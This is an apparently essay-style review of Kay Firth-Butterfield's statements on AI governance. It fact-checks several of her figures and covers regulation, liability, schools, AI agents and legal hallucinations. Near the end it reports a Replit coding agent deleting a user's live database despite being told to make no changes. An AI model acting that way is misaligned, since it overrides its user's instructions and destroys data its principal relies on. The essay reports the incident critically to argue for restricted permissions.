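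The shared vocabulary still has some value. Morley, Floridi, Kinsey and colleagues (2019), in *From What to How*, call the consensus fragile but think designing AI together would be harder without it. Firth-Butterfield made similar use of her ten themes. She knew someone who had set up AI training at a bank and then in government, and she thought moving such lessons between sectors was "relatively straightforward". That is probably true of an introductory course, but it is much less true of a fairness test, because a bank and a hospital make different kinds of mistake and harm people in different ways.

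In January 2021 the Forum launched an alliance of more than 100 companies, governments and other bodies to close what it called an "implementation gap", and conceded that defining ethical standards is easier than building systems that meet them, according to AIwire's *World Economic Forum Tackling Ethical AI* (2021).

### The 85% figure

Firth-Butterfield told the podcast that, according to a Gartner study, 85% of algorithms would be "erroneous because of the bias" by 2022 if nobody dealt with bias. The source was in fact a press release about companies' plans for AI, in which Gartner (2018) predicted that through 2022, 85% of AI projects would "deliver erroneous outcomes due to bias in data, algorithms or the teams" managing them.

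The two versions differ, since a project can deliver some erroneous outcomes even if its algorithm works well most of the time. Gartner also counted biased teams as a cause, not only biased software, and Firth-Butterfield added the condition that nobody deals with bias. Gartner did not explain in its press release how it arrived at 85%, or how many errors a project had to make to be counted, so the prediction is almost impossible to check. Gartner (2022) later found that 54% of AI projects make it from pilot to production, but this does not test the prediction, because biased systems can go into production too.

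Others have garbled the prediction more badly. Packt's *Avoiding AI failure* traces the popular claim that 85% of AI projects fail to deliver to this prediction. Firth-Butterfield kept the link to bias and added a caution, "If that's anywhere near true". She used the figure to argue that teams should include people from the humanities as well as technologists, but her argument doesn't depend on the figure being right.

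### "Both"

In the 2021 ODBMS interview, Firth-Butterfield was asked to choose between soft and hard mechanisms for governing AI and answered only "both". She also said that AI needs every type of governance "from norms to regulation depending on risk", which is close to what she had told the podcast. Her emphasis had changed since 2020, when she introduced AI as "less susceptible to regulation". In 2021 she cited the EU's plans to regulate AI, and a UN call to ban AI that affects human rights, as signs of serious problems.

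One of her answers supports regulation more strongly than she may have intended. When the interviewer asked why companies were slow to put responsible AI into practice, her first reason was that they worried about "what regulations will come" and might waste their research by entering the market too soon. Clear rules would reduce that worry in a way that another voluntary guideline would not.

Firth-Butterfield defined trustworthy AI as tools that "do more good for society than they do harm", which was surprisingly loose for a human rights lawyer. A medical program that helped most patients but regularly failed a small minority could meet this definition. Human rights law exists partly to prevent that kind of trade-off, and the principles she had signed in 2017 called for AI to benefit as many people as possible.

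Firth-Butterfield said many organisations were considering schemes to certify AI, but there was "no way of being certified to certify". Without that, she feared, schemes would multiply until nobody could tell the good from the bad. She thought governments should help and pointed to Singapore, which was certifying people to use its own framework for AI governance.

Standards bodies have since filled part of this gap. Companies can now be certified to ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard for managing AI. The compliance vendor Speeki recommends the standard to boards alongside the Forum's toolkit. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for the certifiers. But ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organisation manages AI, so a certificate does not show that any particular product is accurate or fair.

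She also advised companies to set up ethics boards or internal teams "and then follow the advice". She said companies had an incentive to do so because customers are worried about AI. That may persuade a company to appoint a board, but following its advice is harder when the board objects to a profitable product.

### Every company an AI company

In 2022 MIT Sloan Management Review asked a panel of experts whether responsible AI should be on top management's agenda. Firth-Butterfield strongly agreed. "Every company will be an AI company", she wrote, even one that thinks of itself as a manufacturer, because AI will run in the background and perhaps be used to hire its staff. Companies that use it irresponsibly would face lawsuits, lost customers or lower profits.

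She had given more cautious advice in Deloitte's *Applying AI ethically*, another podcast from her years at the Forum. She told companies not to be "pushed with the idea that everyone will be using AI" and to make buying it "a thoughtful choice". The two statements are compatible if the first is a forecast and the second is advice about each purchase. But if AI comes built into ordinary office software, many companies will never deliberately choose to buy it.

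She told the panel that all employees need to understand responsible AI, but not how AI works. She compared this to airbags, which drivers know not to switch off even if they can't explain them. The comparison supports regulation more than staff training. Drivers can rely on airbags without understanding them because safety law sets requirements and manufacturers have to test their cars. Even good training doesn't give that protection to an employee whose company has bought an untested hiring program.

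While still at the Forum, Firth-Butterfield also became co-host of EqualAI's *In AI We Trust?*, a podcast in which lawmakers, researchers and authors each take on a "big question" in ethical AI. Her co-host, Miriam Vogel of EqualAI, introduced her with an interview about how humanity can benefit equitably from new technologies, a concern Firth-Butterfield had also raised about the Asilomar principles. Firth-Butterfield kept presenting the show after she moved to the Centre for Trustworthy Technology.

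## ChatGPT and after: interviews and speeches since 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and by January 2023 Firth-Butterfield was writing about it. Since then she has warned that people trust false output, that AI's data leaves out much of the world, and that companies are making choices the public should make. She wants people to make those choices now, but has said much less about what they are.

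### ChatGPT and the call for a pause

In *These were the biggest AI developments in 2022*, Firth-Butterfield (2023) called ChatGPT a "black box" but thought it would be "a hugely important tool" if people used it in the right way. She was also impressed by AlphaCode, a DeepMind system that writes programs. She said it beat 72% of human coders in average competitions, and that AI would "cut the number of humans needed to code dramatically". The 72% is DeepMind's estimate of where AlphaCode would rank among recently active users of a contest website. In DeepMind's test contests, it finished near the middle on average.

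She thought businesses were waiting for governments to set rules, and expected them to act once new rules took effect. One of her examples of such rules, the US AI Bill of Rights, was a White House blueprint with no legal force.

She was running the Centre for Trustworthy Technology, part of the Forum's network, when she spoke to European Business Magazine. She advised companies to let staff try ChatGPT only after the legal department had approved it, and never to give it trade secrets. She cited a Samsung memo that she said had "leaked globally" after an employee had ChatGPT transcribe it. According to press reports from spring 2023, Samsung staff put source code and a meeting recording through ChatGPT, which sent them to OpenAI's servers, but nobody showed that they had spread further. Her advice is still sound, because a company loses control of a secret once it is on someone else's server.

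She also told the magazine that generative AI "just predicts the next word, it's not actually intelligent". Next-word prediction describes how these systems produce text but is a poor guide to what they can do. AlphaCode wrote code in much the same way, and she expected systems like it to replace programmers.

Two interviews from 2025 mostly reprint these answers, so they offer little new evidence of her views. Poughia (2025) published one in March, in *Conversations with Trailblazing Women*, and Assured Intelligence (2025) published the other in July. In the July version she still predicts that "there will be a law regulating AI in Europe", although the EU's AI Act had been in force for almost a year.

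The idea of a pause came up early on the podcast she co-hosted. EqualAI's *Davos in Review*, an episode about what she called her "best Davos yet", is subtitled "Should we hit 'pause' on generative AI?" In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* called on laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused.

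Firth-Butterfield led her monthly news round-up for the Forum, *AI leaders call for pause in systems training*, with the letter. Without taking either side, she reported its charge that laboratories were in an "out-of-control race", then set out the case made by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, for his company's approach.

The letter quotes the Asilomar principle on planning for advanced AI, which she had discussed at greatest length in 2017. But a pause would have done little about the risks she was describing to businesses. Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explains that the pause covered only the training of larger models by a few developers, not products already on the market. An employee could still have pasted a trade secret into ChatGPT. The letter's other demands, including liability for harm and a certification system, were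 closer to her concerns.

### A lecture on Big Tech

The World Economic Forum held a summit on generative AI in San Francisco in late April 2023, the month Firth-Butterfield left. She contributed to it but does not seem to have led it. The Forum's *Breaking Down Barriers* (2023) does not list her among the four co-chairs. A Forum podcast recorded a couple of weeks later introduces Cathy Li as the head of AI and the summit's organiser.

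*The Presidio Recommendations on Responsible Generative AI* (World Economic Forum, 2023) lists Firth-Butterfield as a contributor under her new job title. One of its thirty recommendations is independent review of AI products before and after release, possibly with licences. This resembles her earlier proposal for smart toys, but the document does not record who suggested each recommendation.

Her own argument that summer, in an online lecture on 27 June for TU Wien, a university in Vienna, was about power. She questioned the comparison between AI and the printing press, asking whether it was the press or cheap paper that spread knowledge. For generative AI, the equivalent of paper is computing power, and she said 80% of the world did not have enough to create a large language model. According to TU Wien's *Why does AI need to be Trustworthy and the axis of power* (2023), she also criticised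 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, for arguing that technology companies should take charge of responsible AI because governments don't understand the product. "In what other industry would government accept such logic?" she asked.

Aviation is one answer, and it supports her case. American regulators let Boeing employees do much of the safety certification of the 737 MAX. After two crashes killed 346 people, Congress tightened the rules.

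In her slides, *Why does AI need to be Trustworthy and the axis of power*, Firth-Butterfield also asks whether AI needs "a nuclear type regulatory body". Such a body could probably monitor the few companies that train the largest models, because training them requires enormous data centres. It would have much more trouble monitoring the thousands of hospitals and employers that use those models. Insurance, which is listed on the same slide, may be more useful for them, since an insurer can charge a careless hospital more.

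### Who flies the plane

In February 2024 TIME gave Firth-Butterfield one of its Impact Awards in Dubai. In her speech, which Dailymotion hosts with a transcript, she said people had to decide whether to "fly the plane as they do in Star Wars or Star Trek" or hand it over to AI. She called this "a decision we need to make now", because she did not want people to wake up in 2050 wishing they had talked about it sooner.

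Real pilots don't face that choice, because an airliner's autopilot does most of the flying while the pilots stay responsible. It matters which tasks they hand over and whether they can take them back. In 2009 the autopilot of an Air France jet disconnected over the Atlantic after ice blocked its speed sensors. The crew, suddenly flying by hand at high altitude, stalled the aircraft, and everyone on board died. Keeping a person in charge works only if that person stays in practice. Firth-Butterfield has since said she worries about how AI affects "the way that we as humans use our brains".

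In the speech, she didn't name any decision that anyone should take, or say who "we" are. She came closer to an answer in 2025, when she told IAPP that companies were trying to build superintelligent AI although the public had never said they wanted it. She thought "we the people and our elected governments" should decide, not commerce. Her answer doesn't explain how they could do so. An elected government can legislate only for its own territory, and a company might move its work elsewhere, so her answer probably requires a treaty, or at least an agreement among the few countries where such companies operate.

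Despite these concerns, she told TIME, "I'm not an AI pessimist," and said that AI could "open so many beneficial doors" if people got it right.

### Missing data and outnumbered data

Most of Firth-Butterfield's Dubai speech was about data, which she called "the oxygen of AI". She said that about 6.5% of pilots in the US Air Force, where her daughter flies, are women, and that only 3% of those women fly fighters. Men's records therefore far outnumber those of women like her daughter, which could matter if doctors used AI to treat her daughter after an injury. Similarly, she said that most data on heart attacks comes from white American men over 55.

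She then said that most of the text used to train generative AI comes from white men in the global North, because "they've had the pen for longest". The image comes from Jane Austen's *Persuasion*, whose heroine refuses to accept books as evidence about women because men wrote them. Nobody can check Firth-Butterfield's claim exactly, because web pages aren't labelled with the author's race or sex. But nearly half of Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages that many developers use for training, is in English, which only about a fifth of the world's people speak.

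She also contrasted some 3 billion people without internet access with the 180 million or so who used ChatGPT each month. Those without access have a different problem from her daughter's. The Air Force has records on its women pilots, so a developer can test a system on them separately and give their data more weight, but people who have never been online have left few records to reweight. Someone has to collect new data about them, which carries the privacy risks Firth-Butterfield has warned about since 2017.

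Her remedy was to collect data on the world as "we mean it to be". That makes sense for hiring, because a company may not want software to repeat its past choices, but not for heart attacks, because a doctor needs accurate data on how women's hearts fail now.

The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, put the number of people offline at 2.6 billion in 2023 and 2.2 billion in 2025. Firth-Butterfield was still using the 2023 figure in January 2026. The decline counts against her remark to TIME that "we are increasing the digital divide at a huge rate", if the divide means access to the internet. Her remark is easier to defend if the divide means who benefits from AI. In her January 2023 article she noted that many small businesses in the Global South lack the money, skills and computer-readable data to use AI, and a phone connection doesn't provide these.

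She has given different answers on whether generative AI spreads power or concentrates it. In Vienna she doubted the "current rhetoric" that it democratises access, but in the interview that Poughia published she called it "a hugely democratising tool" because small firms could now afford AI. Both views can be true, since a shop in Texas may gain a cheap assistant while a handful of companies decide its price and behaviour. In the same interview she raised the idea of "digital colonisation", in which the rest of the world has to use content from American and European data.

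### Hospitals, liability and classrooms

Firth-Butterfield was diagnosed with breast cancer in 2023, and she told TIME she was grateful that her doctors did not rely too heavily on AI. She was less worried about a machine reading her mammogram than about doctors relying too much on models that sometimes give false information.

The evidence supports that distinction. Her March 2023 round-up described a trial in Leeds in which two medics and an AI program would check each scan, with another review if they disagreed. In a Swedish trial of about 80,000 women, whose first results appeared that August, radiologists working with AI found about 20% more cancers than those working without it and did 44% fewer readings. Researchers can measure a mammogram program's single task against later diagnoses, but a chatbot will answer almost any medical question, and nobody can test all its answers in advance.

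She was advising American hospitals at the time, many of which had no clear rules on staff using ChatGPT. She thought it could safely save doctors time on notes and paperwork, but that relying on it for a diagnosis under pressure could be dangerous. By 2026 she was more cautious about the notes too. In CEO Monthly's *Coexisting With AI*, she warned that doctors who don't check AI notes for hallucinations (false statements presented as fact) might make mistaken diagnoses; this checking takes up some of the time the tool saves.

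Speaking to TIME, Firth-Butterfield asked who is liable if a patient gets sicker or dies. She had put a version of the question on her Vienna slides, where she asked whether developers or users should bear the burden under "Negligence and Product liability". In negligence, the patient must show that someone, such as the doctor, failed to take reasonable care. Under strict product liability, the patient need only show that the product was defective and caused the harm, however careful its maker was.

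She did not choose between negligence and product liability. Negligence puts pressure on the hospital, which knows the patient but can't inspect the software. Product liability puts pressure on the developer, who can fix the fault for everyone. The EU has moved towards product liability with a 2024 directive that treats software as a product and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

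She told TIME that banning AI in schools was the wrong way to protect children, because they would need it at work. She said teachers should stay in charge and could use AI for administration. In 2026 she added that studies show AI can harm learning and critical thinking. One of the best of these studies is a field experiment by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues with nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school. Pupils with ordinary access to GPT-4 did 48% better on practice problems than those without it, but 17% worse in a later exam taken without AI. A version that gave hints rather than answers largely removed the harm. This supports her view that schools should control how pupils use AI, though a teacher's presence alone would not have been enough.

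### Employees, agents and courts

Firth-Butterfield gave her fullest recent interview to The Innovator's *Interview Of The Week* in January 2026, just before Wiley published her book *Co-existing with AI*. The book follows AI through Shakespeare's seven ages of man, from infancy to old age. In the interview, she said that chief executives at the large companies she advises couldn't understand why employees weren't using AI. She explained that "they don't trust you not to sack them, and they don't trust AI".

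Firth-Butterfield recommended training and suggested that companies give every employee her book. Training may reduce distrust of AI, but not of the employer. An employee who fears that a tool will replace her has no reason to show her manager how well it works. Firth-Butterfield did not ask executives for a promise about jobs, which would address that fear.

Her biggest new worry was AI agents, programs that carry out tasks such as sending emails or changing files. She said that many companies let individual departments build their own, and that without proper constraints agents "can create havoc really quickly". She wanted guidelines on what each agent is for and how the company limits it.

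She gave no example, but a good one occurred in July 2025. A coding agent from the company Replit deleted the investor Jason Lemkin's live business database after he had told it to make no changes. A written guideline would not have prevented this, because the agent ignored the instruction it already had, but denying it permission to delete the database would have. Firth-Butterfield's word "constrain" covers both guidelines and restricted permissions, but companies need restricted permissions far more.

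She was most specific about the law. She still belongs to Doughty Street Chambers in London, and she told Addleshaw Goddard's podcast *Inside Tech Minds* that she co-leads its work on AI. She said her colleagues often find hallucinations in the other side's filings, and that one had found a deepfaked medical report in a personal injury case. She told The Innovator that British lawyers who file hallucinated material can go to prison, lose their licence or pay a fine, and that these penalties are "equally applicable" to the head of their chambers or firm.

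That last part is overstated. In June 2025 the High Court in London ruled on two cases with false citations, one of which cited 45 authorities, 18 of them nonexistent. It warned that lawyers could face contempt proceedings and, in the worst cases, prosecution. It also told heads of chambers and managing partners to take practical steps to prevent such filings, and said it would ask at future hearings whether they had. They must therefore answer for their supervision, but the court did not make them guilty of a colleague's contempt.

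She also feared that courts would start "creating precedent based on hallucinations". In a common law system judges follow earlier decisions, so a ruling that relies on an invented case could mislead later courts. In 2025, for example, the Georgia Court of Appeals threw out a trial judge's order in a divorce case because it relied on cases that did not exist. The appeals court caught that mistake, but many people can't afford to appeal.

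Firth-Butterfield told companies that there was no regulation "to speak of", especially in the United States, although she had told IAPP the year before that about a third of American states had some AI legislation. She also said that more and more people were ending up in court for AI-related negligence, and these lawsuits fill part of the gap in regulation. She mentioned a case about a teenager's suicide after a relationship with an AI "lover", probably the one that a Florida mother brought against the chatbot company Character.AI over the death of her fourteen-year-old son. In May 2025 a judge let the mother's product liability claims proceed, which warned other companies that they could face similar claims. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so the case will not produce a ruling on what chatbot companies owe children.

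Lawsuits also come after the harm, as Firth-Butterfield herself said of case law in 2016, and they depend on victims knowing what happened to them. A grieving parent can read the chat logs, but a job applicant rejected by a biased program may never learn that a program was involved.

She therefore wanted companies to train all their staff instead of letting them teach themselves, because "they don't know what they don't know". The EU's AI Act had already required companies that use AI to take measures towards AI literacy among their staff since February 2025. Two weeks after her remark, at a TIME roundtable in Davos on 21 January, she said that wider AI literacy should underpin future certification and trust in AI tools, with workers, parents and other everyday users helping to shape it. Digital Watch's *Davos roundtable calls for responsible AI growth* reports that Yoshua Bengio suggested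 there that AI developers and deployers should have to buy insurance. That would put the cost of safety on the companies, whereas literacy leaves much of the work to their users.

By then she preferred to talk about "wise" use of AI. She told CEO Monthly that this was her term for responsible use, because most people don't want a lecture on ethics but will listen if guardrails save them money.

### Three figures from the 2026 interview

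Firth-Butterfield told The Innovator that each prompt uses about a quarter of a litre of water. That is almost certainly far too high for an ordinary question. Google reported in August 2025 that the median text prompt to its Gemini assistant used 0.26 millilitres, about a thousandth of her figure. The digits nearly match, so someone may have confused millilitres with litres.

Google left out the water that power stations use. Shaolei Ren and colleagues at the University of California, Riverside, included it and estimated in 2023 that GPT-3 used half a litre for every 10 to 50 medium-length responses, or 10 to 50 millilitres each. A 2024 estimate by Ren's group and The Washington Post was much higher, at about half a litre for a 100-word email from GPT-4, so at least one published estimate is as high as hers. But Google measured its own servers, while the other two figures are outside estimates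 for older models. Her worry about teenagers asking AI what to wear is therefore misplaced. She had a stronger case when she mentioned Meta's data centres in South Carolina, because a large data centre can strain a local water supply however little each prompt uses.

She also said generative AI hallucinates "up to 60% of the time". The likely source is a March 2025 test by Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism. Researchers gave eight AI search tools excerpts from news articles and asked for the headline, publisher, date and web address. The task was unusually hard, and the tools got more than 60% of the queries wrong on average, with individual tools ranging from 37% to 94%.

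Later that year the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union had journalists assess about 3,000 answers to questions about the news. The journalists found a significant problem in 45% of the answers and major inaccuracies, including hallucinations, in 20%. Error rates depend so much on the task and the model that a company can't use a single percentage to estimate how much of its data is at risk. A law firm would learn more by checking a hundred of its own AI-assisted citations.

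Her claim that "some 20% of American men have an AI intimate partner" probably comes from a 2025 survey by the Wheatley Institute at Brigham Young University. It found that 19% of American adults, women included, had chatted with an AI system that simulates a romantic partner. Among young men, the share was 31%. But these figures include anyone who had ever tried such a chatbot, even once out of curiosity. In an AP-NORC poll the same year, only 16% of adults said they had used AI for companionship of any kind.
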